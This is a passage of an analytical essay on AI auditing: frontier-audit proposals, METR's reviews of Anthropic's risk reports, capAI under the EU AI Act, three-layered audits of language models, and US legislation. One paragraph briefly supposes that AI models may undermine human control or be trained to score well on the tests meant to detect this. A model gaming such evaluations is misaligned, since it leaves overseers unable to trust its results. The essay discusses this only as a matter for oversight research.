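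Auditors get more access at higher levels, which may include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise documents that nobody outside the company may see. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might examine governance infrequently, review the company again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor its systems automatically in between.

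To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Like Raji and colleagues, they also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. But Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to do the work, and they call only for urgent research into alternatives to fees from the auditee. They therefore leave open how auditors should be paid, the feature with the best experimental evidence. Several co-authors also work at organisations that assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work from the scheme.

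A more basic difficulty is deciding what to audit against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but gives her personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), doubts that the field is ready for much "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests for this, but training may have taught the models to do well on the tests. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and their scheme depends on someone supplying them.

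### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access inside a developer than most outside reviewers. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and why it thinks they are under control. The terms of these reviews changed during the year.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part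 of the review, but it did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that it wanted them to understand its systems as well as it does.

METR used deeper access of this kind to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted eleven weeks and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes data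 on training and computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

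Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. But METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. HireVue's readers had no comparable account of what they were missing.

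The assessment does not fit Raji and colleagues' description of a disguised first-party audit, since METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and published its conclusions. But Anthropic kept some of the controls they warn about. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, a conflict of interest that METR disclosed and addressed by having a colleague review that person's work.

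Strictly speaking, an audit checks a company against a standard, and an estimate of how fast research is accelerating has none. METR's companion review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), comes closer because it compared Anthropic's position with the early warning threshold the company had set itself for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

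METR could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was only slightly under two, and it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have found this difference by testing the models, and it is the clearest case here of access changing what the public learned.

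Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, argued that a reason for keeping material from the public is not a reason for keeping it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that companies could publish a redacted version of an audit and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator, but Byrne's request raises the same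 question of who besides the company may read the evidence.

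## Where ethics-based auditing was adopted, absorbed or replaced

Ethics-based auditing is easier to find in papers and procedures than in companies. AstraZeneca appears to be the only organisation with a detailed published account of an audit under that name. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) reported growing interest from policymakers and organisations, and listed PwC, Deloitte, the consultancy ORCAA and the non-profit ForHumanity among those developing auditing tools. This is evidence of a market for audits, but it does not show that anyone has undergone an ethics-based one.

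Some researchers now use the word "audit" differently, to mean a test of how a language model handles moral dilemmas. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), whose subtitle includes "Audit of Ethical Reasoning", looks inside one small model for neurons that respond to moral dilemmas and counts those whose descriptions concern ethics. Their share was about 5% in every set of dilemmas. A sound judgment about a medical dilemma also draws on medical and legal knowledge, so the low share does not mean that ethics matters little to the model's answers.

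Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave language models more than 600 trolley problems, which typically ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, the models tended to appeal to duties. When they explained their answers afterwards, they appealed more to good consequences.

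Neither study tests whether anyone kept a commitment, so neither is an ethics-based audit in Mökander and Floridi's sense. A lender could promise to treat applicants equally and break that promise even if its model handles trolley problems perfectly. But Samway and colleagues' result should make auditors careful about relying on a model's own explanations. If the reasons a model gives depend on when it gives them, they are weak evidence of why it rejected an applicant.

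### capAI and the EU AI Act

In March 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Floridi and colleagues, including Mökander, released capAI, a procedure for conformity assessments under the Act. The proposal required companies to assess high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, before putting them on the market. The assessment covered the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and technical documentation. The proposal did not explain how to carry it out, so capAI set out the steps, with ethics-based auditing as its "procedural blueprint".

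For most high-risk systems, the company could do the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. Some systems, mainly those for biometric identification, needed an outside assessor, called a notified body. Notified bodies could also use capAI, but Floridi and colleagues designed it mainly for internal control.

The core of capAI is an internal review protocol with 40 items. For each item, a manager or data scientist confirms that the company has done something and supplies a description or document as evidence. The items follow the five stages of a system's life. For a credit-scoring system, they would include the following:

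- Design: the senior manager responsible for AI sets out the company's values, and the project manager assesses the planned system against them.
- Development: the project manager checks whether the data represent the people who will apply for loans, and lists risks to fairness and explainability.
- Evaluation: a data scientist tests the system on extreme values and protected attributes, such as sex, and looks for patterns of failure. The protocol suggests FMEA for this, as SMACTR does.
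- Operation: the product owner plans for changes in the data and sets up a complaints process, while the senior manager schedules regular reviews against the company's values.
- Retirement: the product owner considers the risks of switching the system off, including what will happen to its records.

The completed protocol stays confidential, though the company may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. A short datasheet goes to the EU's database of high-risk systems. The company can also publish a scorecard on the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

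A company with a low-risk system can use capAI voluntarily to show that it follows its own code of conduct. This is close to EBA as Mökander and Floridi first described it. For a high-risk system, the same capAI answers support a declaration that the law requires. The 2021 proposal for that law set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for most violations, and higher fines for some.

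Floridi and colleagues justify using an ethics procedure for a legal purpose by arguing that ethical norms set the highest standard and cover the main problems, such as privacy, bias and explainability. As with EBA, this argument holds only if the company chooses demanding values. The Act's requirements apply whatever the company's values are, so an assessment against those values cannot by itself prove that a system complies.

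Another problem is that the people who build and manage the system answer the 40 items themselves. capAI has the legal force that EBA lacked, but it has no independent auditor unless the company adds one.

The AI Act duties behind capAI do not apply yet. The EU published the final Act in July 2024 and amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and credit, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, from 2 August 2028.

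One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that are meant to accompany the Act. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company that conforms to these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Using capAI does not give a company that presumption, so companies will have less reason to use it as more standards appear.

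### The three-layered approach to language models

An auditor can ask whether a credit-scoring system treats applicants fairly, but a large language model has no single use to judge. One company trains the model and many others build products on it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing audit procedures are inadequate for such models and proposes audits at three levels.

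| Audit | What the auditors examine | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility, and its records of how it built the model | A full report for the developer's management, with selected evidence for authorities and for companies that build on the model |
| Model | The model's capabilities and weaknesses before release, and its training data | A report on the model's properties and limitations |
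| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful, ethical and suited to the model, and how the product affects people and the environment | Logs of the product's effects over time, and results that are public at least in summary |

Governance auditors need the most access, including staff, facilities and internal documents. Model auditors need the model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes. Application auditors often need only to send inputs to the product and study its outputs.

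Mökander and colleagues suggest that model auditors start with four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. Information security here means how hard it is to extract personal data the model has memorised from its training text. For truthfulness, they mention TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions in 38 subject areas that gives a model a percentage score. A high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

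In this scheme, fairness is assessed mostly in application audits, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A model audit can still find bias in the training data. Whether language is toxic can also depend on the setting, and filtering out toxic language can suppress texts by or about marginalised groups.

The results of each audit feed into the others. If a model audit found a model unreliable on medical questions, an auditor of a clinic's chatbot built on that model would check whether the clinic had allowed for this weakness. If the chatbot's logs later showed that it was giving patients false advice, the developer should use those logs to redesign the model and correct its documentation. A governance auditor would check that the developer had a process for doing so.

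Mökander and colleagues' proposal for auditing language models keeps much of EBA. Auditors and developers still work together, monitoring continues after launch, and findings inform the next version of the system. Voluntary ethics principles remain one of several standards for application audits, alongside laws and industry rules. But the proposal requires external auditors at every level, whereas EBA allowed a special unit within the company to do the audit. It also adds open-ended "risk audits" at the governance and model levels, because few agreed standards for language models existed. Looking for unknown risks may uncover more problems than checking compliance, but it gives the auditor no baseline for deciding whether the company passed.

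The largest change in "Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" is that governance and model audits should be obligatory for every developer of large language models. The paper recommends using application audits "more selectively", although they are the best suited to finding discrimination and the only ones that explicitly use ethics principles.

Mökander and colleagues built the blueprint from 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but did not test it on a company. They concede that model audits depend on whether tests measure what they are supposed to measure, which is hard to establish for a concept like truthfulness. They list private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations as possible auditors, but leave open which should do the auditing. That is a serious omission in a scheme that relies on outside auditors, and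 they admit that no procedure is stronger than the institution behind it.

Audits also cannot address some harms. If language models put translators out of work, the models may be working as their developers intended, and the remedy is social and political reform. The scheme could also become outdated quickly. Governance audits are practical while only a few companies can train large models, and model audits become harder to standardise if every user has a personalised version.

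### The standards in frontier audits and AI laws

The 2026 proposal for frontier audits resembles the three-layered approach in its outside auditors, deep access and attention to the whole company, but this does not show that one came from the other. Brundage and colleagues do not mention ethics-based auditing in their executive summary, where they compare AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. However, one of their co-authors, Markus Anderljung, had commented on a draft of the three-layered paper. The clearest influence went the other way, when Mökander and Floridi drew on the 2020 report that Miles Brundage led.

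The scope has narrowed since the 2020 report, from safety, security, privacy and fairness to safety and security, although the risks still include theft of user data, which is part of privacy. Fairness to the people a system affects is not among the four risk categories. An auditor might still treat discrimination as unintended behaviour that harms users, but the proposal does not single it out.

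Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on severe risks too. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and the Commission presents it as a practical tool for complying with the Act, according to European Parliament Research. Under the Code, developers of the most powerful models should have independent outsiders evaluate those models for "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. There are exceptions, for example when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Developers should also consider risks to fundamental rights, which brings the Code closer to EBA's concerns than the American measures are.

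California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law. The Illinois legislature had passed a third bill, SB 315, by June 2026. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies independent third-party audits as the main feature that sets SB 315 apart from the other two.

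In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would evaluate models. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government safety standards.

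The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, is the closest to ethics-based auditing in form. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an annual independent audit of its compliance. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the same version, adds that "very large" developers, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

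A developer would have to keep to commitments it had written itself, as in EBA, but the law would make them binding and decide what they had to cover. The framework would address catastrophic risk, model-weight security and incident handling. Fathom, which supports the bill and employs a co-author of the 2026 audit proposal, describes the bill's single public standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A verifier whose work proved inadequate could lose its licence.

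None of these laws and bills appears to make a set of ethical principles the standard for outside evaluators. Civil society has not pushed them that way either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. In their letter, the groups argue mainly from catastrophic and possibly existential risk, and mention extra protections for children who use chatbots only as a further measure. The White House has moved in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

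### Whether frontier audits supersede ethics-based auditing

Frontier audits can reasonably be seen as replacing ethics-based auditing. They are meant to provide much of what its proponents wanted but could not secure through a voluntary scheme, including independent auditors with deep access and, under some of the bills, penalties for failure. By 2023, Mökander himself was arguing for compulsory external audits of language model developers. If a company wrote a commitment to fairness into its safety and security policies, a frontier auditor could check that too.

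But companies do not have to do that, and frontier audits cover very few of them. EBA was meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a drug company or a bank. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a frontier model, an audit of the model's developer will not show which applicants the bank rejects. Mökander and colleagues would leave that to an application audit, which the frontier proposal does not include.

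Frontier audits also cover different harms from ethics-based audits. Floridi and colleagues analysed 106 cases in which AI systems had failed ethically. Half involved privacy and about 30% involved bias. An audit for catastrophic risk would have caught few of them, which suggests that the two kinds of audit serve different purposes. This does not make frontier audits less worthwhile, since a rare catastrophe could do more damage than all 106 cases together.

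Some AI systems are still audited for fairness. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of AI systems that companies use in employment decisions, and the EU AI Act will cover recruitment and credit, though companies will mostly assess their own systems. Autonomy is less well protected. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among their risks, but a system can weaken people's control over their decisions without addicting them. If no law or safety policy covers such an effect, an outsider can audit a company only against principles the company has adopted, and usually needs its cooperation.
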